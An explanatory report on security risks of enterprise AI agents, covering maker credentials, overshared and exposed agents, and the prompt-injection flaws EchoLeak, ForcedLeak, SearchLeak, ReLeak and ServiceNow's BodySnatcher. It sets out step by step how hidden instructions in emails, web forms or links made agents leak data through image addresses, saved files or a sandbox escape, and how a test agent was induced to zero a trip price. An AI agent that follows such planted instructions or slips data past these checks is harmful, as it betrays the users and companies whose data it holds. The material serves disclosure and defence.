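One reading is that nobody approved the access. On this reading, Microsoft switched a feature on, nobody read the notice, and the company got an agent that no one there had asked for. This fits changes that took effect without any action by the customer, such as the switch to models on OpenAI's own computers. If this reading holds in general, the simple remedy is for vendors to leave new access off until an administrator agrees to it.

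On the other reading, many people made small decisions within their own jobs. In Tom's case, an executive bought Copilot, an administrator left agents on, a colleague shared a site with all staff, Maria built an agent to save her department time, and Tom asked a question. All of them acted reasonably, except perhaps the colleague who shared the site.

The second reading explains more of the access that employees use, since an agent usually reaches a file only after several people have acted. It also means that opt-in defaults would help less than critics hope. If Microsoft had asked Tom's administrator whether employees could use agents, the administrator would probably have said yes, but would still not have asked the finance department whether sales staff should know what discounts suppliers give the company.

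## What happens when employees build agents that carry their own login rights?

Maria's contracts agent searched SharePoint with Tom's permissions. Many other agents run on their maker's embedded credentials, so colleagues can use the maker's access even if they have none of their own.

### How a payroll analyst builds an agent

Suppose Ruth, a payroll analyst, spends several days a month answering questions about payslips and wants an agent to take over. Microsoft offers her two tools. In Agent Builder, the simpler one, she describes what the agent should do and adds files or websites for it to use. In Copilot Studio, she can also choose from more than a thousand connectors. Anyone with a licence for Power Apps, Microsoft's tool for building business applications with little programming, can create an agent in Copilot Studio, and by default there is no formal review, according to the company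 Pluto Security.

Ruth chooses Copilot Studio:

1. She writes instructions in ordinary language. The agent should help employees understand their pay and discuss only the salary of the person asking.
2. She adds the company's pay policy as a knowledge source, which the agent can search.
3. She adds a tool that looks up rows in the salary table. To do this, she picks a connector for the payroll database and logs in.
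4. In the tool's settings, under "Credentials to use", she chooses between the user's login and her own, which Microsoft calls "maker-provided credentials".
5. She publishes the agent to Teams and shares it with a group of 300 colleagues.

If Ruth chooses the user's login in step 4, the agent works when she tests it because she can read the salary table, but it fails for her colleagues, who can't read it. Once she switches the agent to her own login, it works for everyone.

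Duffy (2026) described this situation on a Microsoft support forum in January. He wanted colleagues to get ServiceNow data through his agent and thought his own read-only access was enough. A coworker showed him the setting for maker-provided credentials, which solved the problem.

When Ruth publishes the agent, she sees a warning that anyone she shares it with "can use the original author's credentials", as Pentyala (2025) showed in a tutorial. The warning is accurate, but it probably won't stop her, because she chose the setting so that her colleagues could use her credentials.

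### What a colleague can find out

The choice in step 4 determines what Tom can learn from Ruth's agent:

| | With Tom's login (delegated access) | With Ruth's login (embedded credentials) |
|---|---|---|
| Tom asks for his own salary | He gets it only if the payroll database lets him read his own row | He gets it |
| Tom asks for Maria's salary | He gets nothing | He gets it unless the model refuses |
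| Tom asks the agent to change his salary, and Ruth has added an editing tool | The database rejects the change | The change goes through unless the model refuses |
| Name in the payroll database's log | Tom | Ruth |

Ruth told the agent to discuss only the salary of the person asking, but the database will return any row Ruth is allowed to read. Maria's privacy therefore depends on the model following that instruction every time, whatever Tom types.

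Computer scientists call this fault the confused deputy. It occurs when a program has more rights than the person directing it, and that person gets the program to use those rights for them. The payroll database works correctly. It confirms that Ruth may read Maria's row, but nothing in the request shows that Tom asked for it.

Ruth could keep using her own login and avoid much of the danger by having ordinary software fill in the name for each lookup from the user's Teams account. Tom could then get only his own row. In the version she built, the model fills in the name from the conversation, so Tom can influence whose row it looks up.

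Misuse is hard to notice in the log. Ruth might open 20 salary records on a normal day. If all 300 colleagues ask the agent about their pay on payday, the log shows 320 lookups under Ruth's name, and five of them could be Tom checking what his team earns. To find out, the company would have to match the lookups with the agent's conversation records, if it kept them.

### Which login was the default?

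The first version of Copilot Studio, released in late 2023, was the least secure. By default, it published agents to the web without requiring a login. Michael Bargury of Zenity said in Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024) that makers could also build their own identity into an agent, which let a stranger talk to it over the internet and act as the maker. Agents had used the maker's login by default "for many months", according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024).

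In July 2024, Microsoft's *Configuring end user authentication* said an agent could use either its maker's login or the user's. It recommended the maker's login for low-risk uses, such as finding a support team's phone number, and the user's login for data that only some people may see. By July 2025, the user's login was the default for connectors, according to Microsoft's *Use connectors in Copilot Studio*. In 2026, Microsoft listed the same default for connectors and automated flows. New agents also required a login, and only the maker could use a new agent until the maker shared it.

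Some tools had a different default. One is computer use, which lets an agent operate a Windows computer by clicking and typing. In March 2026, its preview version still used the maker's login unless the maker changed the setting, according to Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*.

Researchers at BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling access to powerful accounts, describe the problem as more general. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart says that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's login. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* says only that it "often" does. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged in February that the creator's login was the default for "certain tools", so an agent's default probably depends on which tools its creator adds. Neither company says how many agents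 run on their creator's login.

Administrators can forbid makers from using their own logins, but Microsoft allows both kinds of login by default. Microsoft first promised the general release of this control for 19 September 2025, according to Handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication*, and then for 30 October, according to a copy of a later notice at itelio. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) gave August 2026 as the new date. Companies could use a preview in the meantime.

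Blocking makers' logins also disrupts existing agents. Every agent already in the affected environment (a container in which a company keeps agents under common rules) immediately starts asking users to log in. Agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event stop working, because nobody is there to log in for them. A company that relies on such agents has to exempt them or find them another login, such as an agent identity.

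### Who may share an agent, and what happens to the files

An agent made in Agent Builder is private at first. Its maker can then share it with everyone in the organisation or with up to 98 named people and groups, according to Microsoft's *Share and manage agents*. The limit wouldn't have stopped Ruth from sharing hers with all 300 of her colleagues, because a single group can contain them all.

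Unlike Ruth's salary tool, an agent made in Agent Builder uses only the SharePoint files that the person asking may open. If Ruth adds a folder of pay guidelines that Tom can't open, the agent answers Tom's questions without using it. Microsoft lets makers share the files along with the agent, but only if they share the agent with named people or groups.

This solves Tom's problem by giving him permission to open the files. He can now open them in SharePoint, and since Copilot searches everything he has access to, they may also turn up when he asks Copilot about something else. If Ruth later removes him from the agent, he keeps his access to the files. When she updates the agent, Microsoft tells her to share it again with the same people, which also shares the files again.

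Ruth can only pass on files that she has permission to share. Microsoft includes only the files and folders she added to the agent, so Tom doesn't get the rest of the site. Sensitivity labels still apply.

For agents built on SharePoint files, Microsoft recommends sharing with specific users. This keeps the agent's audience small, but it can also create new file permissions. Sharing the agent with the whole organisation lets more people use it but doesn't give any of them new access to the files.

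Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents* reported that Microsoft changed the sharing rules on 22 May 2026. Before then, it said, employees could share an agent with anyone without an administrator seeing the decision. Afterwards, administrators could allow sharing with everyone, restrict it to certain people or block it.

Most of this predated May. itelio's *New admin control in Microsoft 365 admin center for org-wide sharing* shows that Microsoft had announced a control over organisation-wide sharing by September 2025. Microsoft's instructions from April 2026 already described the three settings and the sharing of SharePoint files. The May date seems to mark an update to Microsoft's documentation more than a new rule.

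The control also does less than Collab365 suggested. The default is still "All users", so employees can share agents with the whole organisation unless an administrator changes it. Even the strictest setting wouldn't have stopped Maria from sharing her agent with Tom, and changing the setting doesn't affect agents that employees have already shared. The control covers only agents built in Agent Builder. In Copilot Studio, where Ruth built hers, administrators can instead limit how many people a maker can share an agent with.

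### The case for employee-built agents

Ruth knows which payslip questions come up every month and which rules confuse people. An IT department would have to learn this from her, and a small payroll agent might wait a long time behind larger projects. By early 2026, non-programmers were building agents at most large American companies, which suggests that many companies find this argument convincing.

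Microsoft makes a similar case from its own experience with SharePoint agents, which anyone with edit rights to a site can create from its content in a few clicks. In Microsoft's *Unlocking knowledge through intelligence*, Siobhan Flanigan, a marketing communications manager, says that people engage less as they get more content, and that agents help by narrowing the search. Such an agent is fairly safe if it only reads a site that its users can already open.

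A stored login can be a sensible choice. Pentyala built an agent that lets people fill in a registration form and then adds a record to a database through the maker's connection, so users don't need their own database accounts. If the tool can only add registrations, users can't read other people's registrations through it.

Companies had already faced this problem with low-code apps, which employees assemble from ready-made forms and connectors. Copilot Studio is part of Power Platform, Microsoft's set of low-code tools, and uses the same connectors. Zenity Labs calls embedded maker credentials "a recurring security issue" in low-code apps. At the Black Hat security conference in 2023, Bargury demonstrated that guests (outsiders with accounts in a company's tenant) could copy entire databases using credentials that employees had shared with everyone.

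Agents make the old problem harder to contain. A low-code app has fixed fields and buttons, so its maker can try each one before sharing it. Ruth can't test every question that 300 colleagues might ask her agent, because they can ask for anything in their own words and the model selects which tool to use and what to look up.

### Agents open to the internet

The largest studies of badly configured agents come from Zenity. Its researchers scanned the internet for Copilot Studio agents by trying likely web addresses and checking which belonged to real agents. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* reports that they found tens of thousands, including agents that required a login.

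A year earlier, Zenity had found "thousands" of public agents that outsiders could explore. In 2024, Bargury told Dark Reading that a search for open agents had turned up tens of thousands. He then described testing which of them would respond to him, so the lower number is the better estimate of how many exposed something. In one agent, Zenity found a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company.

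Microsoft has since made agents require a login by default. PC Gamer pointed out that this doesn't protect agents built before the change. Makers can also still remove the requirement. Using public search engines for internet-connected systems, Pluto Security took seconds to find three working company agents that required no login. This shows that such agents are easy to find, but three are too few to show how common the mistake is.

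### A travel agent that gave away a trip

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, tests what a customer could do with an agent that has too much access. Tenable's researchers built an AI travel agent in Copilot Studio that could create, look up and edit bookings. They filled a SharePoint file with invented customers and card details, and gave the agent restrictive instructions.

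They also gave it a tool that fetches one booking at a time, so that customers would see only their own. When a researcher asked for bookings 23 to 25, the agent called the tool three times and returned the card details from all three. The tool limited how much the agent could fetch in one call but not how many calls it could make, and nothing checked whose bookings it was fetching.

The researchers then had the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Customers were supposed to be able to change their travel dates or the number of guests, but the editing tool could also change the price. Tenable recommends splitting up data and limiting agents to the fields they need. If the prices had been in a separate table that the agent could only read, it could not have changed them.

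Tenable, which sells a product for securing AI systems, built the agent itself, so the test can't show how many real travel companies have this problem. But an employee without security training could easily make the same mistakes. Even a careful employee could reasonably assume that a tool for fetching one booking will show customers only one booking.

### Microsoft's list of common mistakes

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers published ten misconfigurations they had seen in real agents. Two of these are sharing an agent too widely and not requiring users to log in. Two others are running the agent on its maker's login and pasting a password or access key into the agent, where others may be able to read it.

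Four of the mistakes concern what the agent can do. It may send requests directly to web addresses, which bypasses the controls built into connectors, or send emails to recipients the model chooses. It may also have MCP tools that nobody reviewed, or no instructions about its purpose. The last two mistakes are leaving unused agents in place and letting agents run without an owner.

One agent can have many of these problems. In Microsoft's example, a support employee connects a help desk agent to an internal database and decides not to require a login because the agent is only for colleagues. Microsoft says this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems, and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one like it.

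Microsoft didn't publish how many agents had each problem, although its researchers were better placed than any outside firm to count them. It did publish searches that customers of Defender, its security product, can use to look for the problems themselves.

Such checks are less useful if the records are incomplete. Knowles (2026) reported in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio didn't log when someone published a new version of an agent or changed its login requirement, sharing or conversation logging. An employee with editing rights could have opened an agent to the internet, switched off its conversation log and copied its data as an anonymous visitor. The security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversation.

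Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, but Microsoft confirmed the problem, rated it "important" and fixed it by October. In later tests, changes to the login requirement and to conversation logging again appeared in the log only some of the time. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce those later results.

### When the maker leaves

Suppose Ruth moves from payroll to marketing. If the company removes her access to the salary table, her agent stops working, and 300 colleagues will soon notice. If the company forgets, the agent keeps answering questions about salaries, and nobody notices that it is using rights Ruth should no longer have.

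If Ruth leaves, the company loses the person who understood the agent. Microsoft warns that agents whose owners have left may keep running and accessing data with nobody responsible for them. Ruth's agent could still reach the salary table unless the company also cancelled the login stored in it. A forgotten agent can still be a risk because it will answer anyone who finds it. Microsoft's searches therefore flag published agents that nobody has used for 30 days and agents whose owners' accounts are disabled.

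Since May 2026, administrators have been able to transfer ownerless agents in bulk to the former owner's manager, who becomes responsible for agents they may never have heard of. Administrators have to start each transfer themselves, though Microsoft planned to automate this, according to Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* (2026). The feature covers only agents from Agent Builder, so administrators couldn't use it to reassign Ruth's.

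It is better to find a successor before the maker leaves. Agent Builder originally let only the maker manage an agent, but makers can now add other owners with the same rights, according to Topedia's *Copilot Agent Builder supports multiple agent owners and a redesigned sharing experience*.

### Agents that other agents can call

In May 2025 Microsoft introduced Connected Agents, a Copilot Studio feature that lets one agent use another. It saves makers from building the same thing twice. If the customer service team has an agent that sends well-formatted official emails, other teams can connect their agents to it.

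Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* found that Microsoft made new Copilot Studio agents available by default to every other agent in the same environment. Copilot Studio didn't show owners which agents had connected to theirs. When one agent called another, the call appeared in the calling agent's activity record but not in the record of the agent it called.

Zenity demonstrated the risk with a customer support agent that sent emails from its maker's mailbox, so that replies would come from the company's support address. The researchers then played a departing employee who wanted to cause trouble. They connected a second agent to the first and used it to send emails from the support address. Both agents were Zenity's own, and Zenity sells a product that shows such connections.

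If Ruth left the default on, a colleague in the same environment could connect his agent to hers and share his with people outside her group of 300. They could then ask about salaries, and the payroll database would record every lookup under Ruth's name. If her tool used each user's login instead, the second agent would give them no extra access, because the database would check their own permissions.

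If Ruth lets a colleague help edit her agent, he can also connect a second agent to it that answers certain questions. Pluto Security found that the usual maker role doesn't let her read the instructions of an agent that someone else has added. The chat doesn't show which agent wrote an answer either, so Ruth's colleagues would mistake the second agent's replies for her agent's.

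## How can one email or web form turn an agent against its user?

Suppose a stranger emails Tom an offer for office furniture. Further down, the email contains instructions to collect confidential figures and send them to a web address. Tom never opens the email, but a week later he asks Copilot which suppliers have written to him. Copilot's search retrieves the email, and the model follows the stranger's instructions as if Tom had given them.

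This attack is called indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text a model receives. The attack is indirect because the stranger puts his instructions into something Copilot will read, such as an email, a document or a web form, rather than giving them to Copilot directly.

Delegated access doesn't prevent this, because Tom is allowed to read both the email and the figures. If the agent used its maker's stored login, the stranger could reach the maker's data as well.

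Injected instructions can also make an agent change records, as researchers showed with ServiceNow's agents. The best-documented flaws in Copilot and Agentforce, called EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, all involve data theft. Security companies found these flaws and published the details after Microsoft and Salesforce had fixed them.

### Why a model can't reliably separate content from commands

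Websites had a similar problem long before language models. A website might take the name a visitor typed into a form and paste it into a command for its database. If the visitor typed a piece of a command instead of a name, the database would run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

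A language model has no separate input for text it must not follow. Tom's question, Microsoft's instructions and the stranger's email all reach it as one long sequence. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, compares the problem to SQL injection and argues that models can't distinguish text by its source once they process it.

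Developers can label the parts of the sequence and train a model to give the user's words priority. This makes injection less likely to succeed but can't rule it out, because the model interprets the labels along with everything else.

Filtering the text beforehand is also difficult. A website can reject a postcode that contains a semicolon, but an email has no fixed format to check. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, gives this as the reason injected instructions are harder to filter out than SQL commands.

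Many legitimate emails also contain instructions. Tom's manager or a thief could write "Please send me the latest figures before Friday," and Tom may want Copilot to act on it if it comes from his manager. A filter strict enough to stop every such sentence would make Copilot useless for email. If a company receives 500,000 outside emails a month, even a filter that wrongly blocks only one in 1,000 will make Copilot ignore 500 legitimate messages.

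### Three conditions for data theft

Willison says that an attacker can steal data through an agent whenever the agent combines three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

An agent that lacks any one of them is much safer. If Ruth's payroll agent never read anything from outside the company, a stranger would have no way to give it instructions, even though it could read every salary. An agent that answers questions from public product manuals can read what strangers write more safely because it has no confidential data to leak.

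Copilot needs the first two conditions to do its job, because Tom wants it to read both company files and emails from customers. That leaves blocking the ways data can get out, which is harder than it sounds. Even if an agent can't send email, data can leak when a browser displays its answers.

An attacker can use an image to steal data through an agent. To display an image, a browser requests it from a web address, which can contain extra text, and the server at that address can record the request. If an attacker gets an agent to include an image whose address contains a confidential number, the browser sends that number to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image, even if the user doesn't click on anything.

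### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot treated as a request

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it in the spring, finished in May and published an advisory on 11 June.

The attack started with an ordinary email that anyone could send. The victim didn't have to open it. He only had to ask Copilot a question that would make its search retrieve the email, and Aim Labs made this more likely by covering several common office topics in the email.

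Microsoft had protections at several points, and the attack got past each of them:

1. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checked incoming content for injected instructions. It missed the email because Aim Labs had written it as if it were addressed to a person.
2. A filter removed links and images from outside websites from Copilot's answers. It overlooked a less common way of writing them.
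3. The browser loaded images only from approved websites. These included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

The trust boundary between outside email and company data failed first, because a stranger's message could direct what Copilot did with Tom's files. The boundary around Microsoft's network then failed because a trusted service sent the data outside it.

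According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the attack could take any text that Copilot was working with, including the earlier conversation and the emails, files and chats that Copilot had retrieved. If Tom had asked about a supplier's contract, the attack could have taken the contract too. The email could also include an instruction not to mention it as a source, so Tom might have noticed only a broken image.

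Ravia, who led Aim Labs, wrote that as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Ravia also reported that Microsoft had confirmed no customers were affected.

Ravia called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" AI vulnerability, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click a link or do anything else unusual. Willison saw less novelty in it, describing it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both can be right, because the basic method was old but Aim Labs made it work without a click in a product that many large companies used for their most sensitive files.

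### ForcedLeak: a web form and an expired address

ForcedLeak affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature. When someone fills in a form on a company's website, Web-to-Lead adds them to the company's list of potential customers, or leads. Anyone can fill in the form, and its description field has room for long instructions.

The instructions sat in the customer database like any other enquiry until an employee asked Agentforce about that lead. The agent then carried out both the employee's request and the stranger's instructions. Salesforce's software treated everything in the database as equally trustworthy, even though strangers had written some of it.

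An attacker could have obtained customers' contact details, information about current deals and internal messages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Noma, the security company that found the flaw, demonstrated it with leads' email addresses.

The data got out through the address of an image, as with EchoLeak. Salesforce also limited which websites could supply images, but one approved domain had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5, and Salesforce's systems would still have trusted it. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison called the flaw a classic example of his three conditions.

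Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. It also took back the expired domain. Noma announced its findings on 25 September.

Salesforce described the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The company was therefore trying to stop agents that followed instructions in a web form from sending the data anywhere, but wasn't promising that its agents would ignore those instructions.

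Neither Noma nor Salesforce reported that anyone had used ForcedLeak to steal data, but Salesforce didn't rule it out in its public statement. Noma advised companies to check their existing leads for suspicious instructions. This was sensible because blocking the route by which data could leave didn't delete anything strangers had already submitted.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

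SearchLeak started with a link instead of an email. A link to Copilot's search page can include search terms, so a colleague could send Tom a ready-made search for the travel policy. But Copilot treated those terms as instructions too, so an attacker could send Tom a link that told Copilot to find something in his mailbox and put it in the address of an image.

Tom had to click the link once. It led to a real Microsoft website, so he had little reason to be suspicious, and security software that looks for fake login pages probably would not have blocked it.

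The attacker's instructions arrived in the place reserved for Tom's own request, rather than in something Copilot read, so strictly speaking this is not indirect prompt injection. Labelling emails and documents as untrusted would not have helped, because the attacker's words were labelled as Tom's.

Copilot's protection against dangerous formatting failed because it took effect only once an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image by then. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was on the list of approved websites. Bing then fetched the image from the attacker's server, passing on the data contained in the image's address.

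Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that the attacker could reach emails, calendar entries and files that the victim could open. Taler works for Varonis, the data security company that found the flaw. The demonstration extracted only the title of an email, but titles sometimes contain login codes, and a thief who gets a code before it expires may be able to get into another account.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June 2026, according to *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Varonis published it on 15 June but didn't say when it had reported it to Microsoft. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer security team, knew of no real attacks, according to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*.

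Varonis had earlier used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, and Taler was surprised that it also worked against the business version. In August 2026, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another attack on the consumer version. It combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft fixed that flaw too.

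### ReLeak: three new exits from Copilot

Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose team found EchoLeak, in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, Cato's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

All three began like EchoLeak. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question that caused it to retrieve the email. Copilot then followed the instructions, using information that the victim had permission to see. The attacks differed in how the data got out:

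- Through an image: Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server. SearchLeak had used a similar exit.
- Through a saved file: Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained a link with the information in it. Microsoft's own background processing followed the link.
- Through code: Copilot can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a table. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated area that is supposed to have no network connection. The researchers got around the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server.

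The saved file is the strangest of these ways to steal data because the theft could happen after the conversation ended, so closing Copilot when an answer looked odd would not have stopped it. In Cato's tests, the data arrived one to eight minutes later, even if nobody opened the file, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026).

The sandbox is the clearest case of a protection that didn't work as Microsoft had promised. According to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. Agents from Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can run code with the same kind of tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

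Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the images on 15 November, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The image flaw therefore remained unfixed for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Customers didn't have to install anything because Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

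### The four cases compared

| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesforce Agentforce | Microsoft 365 Copilot's search | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Entry point | Email | Public web form | Link to a Microsoft website | Email |
| What the user had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Ask the agent about the lead | Click the link | Ask Copilot a question |
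| Data within reach | Conversation, and emails, files and chats Copilot had retrieved | Customer contacts, deals and internal messages | Emails, calendar and files the user could open | Confidential information the user could see |
| Way out | Image address, through Teams | Image address, through an expired domain | Image address, through Bing | Image address through Bing, link in a saved file, or code |
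| Reported to the vendor | January 2025 | 28 July 2025 | No date given | 29 July to 20 August 2026 |
| Fixed | May 2025 | 8 September 2025 | Early June 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |
| Made public | 11 June 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Severity out of 10 | 9.3 or 7.5 | 9.4 | 6.5 or 7.5 | 8.6 for the code flaw |
| Known real attacks | None | None reported | None | None |

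The severity scores depend heavily on who assigns them. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, lists both scores for EchoLeak. Noma itself assigned the 9.4 for ForcedLeak, according to Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025).

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains that Microsoft's score was lower because the victim had to click, whereas the database's score was based on no user action being needed. Microsoft's score fits Varonis's description better on this point. Antipov reports that the score for ReLeak's code flaw rose from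 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Because scores can vary between raters and change on review, SearchLeak's lower score is weak evidence that Copilot had become safer since EchoLeak.

### Has anyone stolen data this way?

No customer is known to have lost data through any of the four flaws, but the evidence is stronger for EchoLeak than for ReLeak. Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, and it was in a good position to look for suspicious requests because the stolen data would have passed through a Teams service it runs. The public assurance about ReLeak comes from Cato, which doesn't run Copilot and would probably hear of a theft only if a victim or Microsoft told it.

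A victim might not notice either. Tom would see an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image, and the access log would show that he had used Copilot to read files he was allowed to read. The lack of reports is evidence against large-scale theft, which would probably have left traces, but much weaker evidence against a single theft from a carefully chosen company.

The companies that found these flaws also sell security products, which gives them a reason to publish dramatic names and high scores. Ravia's post announcing EchoLeak advertised Aim's protection against this type of attack. Noma, which had raised $100 million earlier in 2025, sells security for AI agents, and Varonis and Cato sell protection too. But the flaws were real, since Microsoft and Salesforce confirmed them by fixing them.

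A company also can't estimate from the published cases how likely an attack is to succeed. Researchers usually publish the attempt that worked, after they have had weeks to adjust it. They rarely publish how many emails Copilot ignored or the classifier caught.

### Why did the same kind of flaw return after EchoLeak?

Cato's researchers wrote that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Faisal reports that they blame this on Copilot, which still can't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Microsoft's protections against injection didn't stop any of the three ReLeak attacks. The researchers' criticism is strong because EchoLeak also got in through an email, and Microsoft had had more than a year to improve its email defences.

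Blocking the routes by which data can leave is easier than blocking malicious instructions, because nobody can test every sentence that a stranger might write to Copilot. An engineer can remove an expired domain from a list and check that it is gone. Salesforce understandably responded to ForcedLeak by restricting where its agents could send data, but an attacker can still use the same kind of email or form to look for another route.

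*Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (Security Boulevard, April 2026) describes two examples. In the first, researchers again hid instructions in a public form that fed an Agentforce agent, but this time the agent could email the customer data out. In the second, someone could use a SharePoint form to make a Copilot agent email customer data to an outside address. A list of approved image addresses can't stop these attacks because the agents have permission to send email. Both companies also fixed these flaws.

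The list of approved websites was itself a weak point, because it controls which server the browser contacts but not what that server does next. EchoLeak used Teams to get around the list, and SearchLeak and ReLeak used Bing. Bing was on the list that Ravia published in 2025, so anyone who read about EchoLeak could have looked for a Bing service that fetches outside addresses. Microsoft needs some of these entries because Copilot shows pictures from other Microsoft products, but it could have checked every approved service for the behaviour that EchoLeak exploited in Teams.

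Copilot also gained more ways to send data out. Reddy and Gujral noted that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own at the time of EchoLeak. By the summer of 2026, Copilot Cowork could send them with the user's approval. Two of the ReLeak exits depended on creating files and running code, which are useful abilities for office work. Each new ability has to be safe even when a stranger controls what the agent does with it, which is much harder to achieve than making it work correctly for Tom.

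Finding flaws has become easier too. For ReLeak, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed why Copilot had refused a request and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can use the same approach. So can Microsoft, which has the advantage of seeing Copilot's internal workings while it tests.

### Are several imperfect layers enough?

Microsoft puts several protections in the attacker's way. Its classifier checks incoming text, filters check Copilot's answers, the browser restricts where images come from, and the sandbox isolates code. Salesforce calls the same idea "defense-in-depth." The argument is that no layer has to be perfect if an attacker must get past all of them.

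Layering protections can help. If three layers each independently missed one attack in ten, only one attack in 1,000 would get through all three. EchoLeak needed a separate trick for each protection, and SearchLeak would have failed without lucky timing. When Microsoft repairs a layer, it also does so for every customer at once.

Attackers can refine their emails against one layer of defense at a time until something passes, then use the finished attack against many companies that use the same service. An attack that took 1,000 failures to develop may then work repeatedly. The layers make an attack harder to develop, which probably keeps out careless attackers, but they offer less protection against a well-funded group that wants one company's acquisition plans.

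The main alternative is to stop outside content from influencing what an agent does with private data. Ravia argues that an email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to information inside it. Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating outside content from private data and giving content different access rights depending on its source. If ordinary software enforces this separation, the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

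Strictly separating outside emails from internal documents would make Copilot less useful. Suppose a supplier emails Tom a new price list and he asks Copilot whether the prices match the contract. Copilot needs to read the email and the internal contract together to answer, so the separation would block this question along with the attack, and Tom would have to compare the two documents himself. A company could instead allow the comparison but prevent Copilot from loading images, creating links or sending anything until Tom starts a new conversation. Tom would get his answer, but he would have to start a new conversation before Copilot could email the supplier about a wrong price.

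## What can go wrong when a hijacked agent can change records and accounts?

The attacks on Copilot and Agentforce sent confidential data outside the company. If an agent can also edit records, an attacker can use it to create an account for themselves, raise a salary or rewrite a support ticket. ServiceNow's agents are a good example of this risk because many companies use ServiceNow's software to create accounts.

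AppOmni, a company that sells security for business cloud software, reported two ways to attack ServiceNow's agents. BodySnatcher let an outsider pose as any employee and have an agent create an administrator account. Second-order prompt injection let someone who wrote a support ticket make one agent call on a more powerful one. ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher within a week, but said it had intended the behaviour that allowed the ticket attack.

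### BodySnatcher: how an outsider became an employee

Before ServiceNow had AI agents, it had Virtual Agent, a chatbot that follows fixed scripts for tasks such as filing a ticket. Companies can connect it to Slack or Teams so employees can order a laptop without opening ServiceNow.

When a message arrives this way, ServiceNow must check that the connection is genuine, which it can do using a secret, a kind of password for programs. It must also identify the employee who wrote the message so that it can apply the right permissions.

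ServiceNow later added connections that let outside programs reach its AI agents. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, found that both checks were weak, as AppOmni reported:

- Every ServiceNow customer had the same secret. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any company where these connections were active.
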